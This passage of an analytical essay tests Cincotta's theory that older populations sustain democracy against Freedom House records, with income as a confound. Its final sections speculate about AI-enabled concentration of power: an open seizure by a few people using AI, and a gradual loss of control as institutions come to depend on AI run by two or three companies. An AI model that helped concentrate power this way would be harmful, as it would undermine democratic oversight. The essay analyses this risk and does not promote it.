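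| At least one of Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela would become Free | None did |
| Benin, Ghana and Mali would all stop being Free | Benin and Mali did, but Ghana did not |

The theory did better at predicting which young democracies would fail than where new ones would arise. It did not predict the declines in older countries. Hungary, Serbia, Montenegro and Ukraine all dropped from Free to Partly Free in the same decade, and the United States' score fell, though it remained Free.

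Income is the main reason to doubt that age itself protects democracy. As countries get richer, people have fewer children, and richer countries also tend to have more stable governments, better schools and larger middle classes. Rich countries would therefore tend to be both old and democratic even if age had no effect on politics. Cincotta acknowledges that the formerly communist countries that had not become democracies by 2007 had similar incomes and levels of urbanization. His study of coups separates out very small countries and those that depend on oil or minerals, but does not control for income.

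Comparing countries with the same income but different age structures would help separate the effect of age from that of income. Even then, good schools for girls could both lower birth rates and strengthen democracy. The record is therefore better evidence that older countries have tended to stay democratic than that aging keeps them democratic.

It also provides little evidence about the oldest societies. In 2021 only Japan, Germany, Italy and Portugal had reached what Cincotta calls the post-mature phase, in which middle-aged and older people are the majority. All four are democracies, but none has been that old for long. In an earlier essay, Cincotta wrote that it was too early to know how well democracies last once the median age passes 45, and saw possible early signs of trouble in southern Europe.

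### Concentrated AI control in an older society

If a few people openly tried to use AI to seize power, a democracy with an older population would probably be harder to overthrow than one with a younger population, judging by the record on coups and democratic survival. But if they succeeded, the older country would have fewer of the young people who often force rulers to make concessions. China has an aging population, a one-party state and some of the world's leading AI companies. Cincotta lists its Communist Party among the regimes that aging has not weakened.

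A gradual loss of control would be harder to detect in these data. Freedom House could still rate a country Free after its ministries, hospitals and banks came to depend on AI systems run by two or three companies. Elections would continue, and older people would vote. If Vlandas is right about what older voters punish, the companies and the government would have more to fear from rising prices than from rising unemployment.

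The past stability of democracies with older populations may also have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders, as some did in South Korea in 2024. Researchers have no record of how such a democracy fares without people who can refuse.
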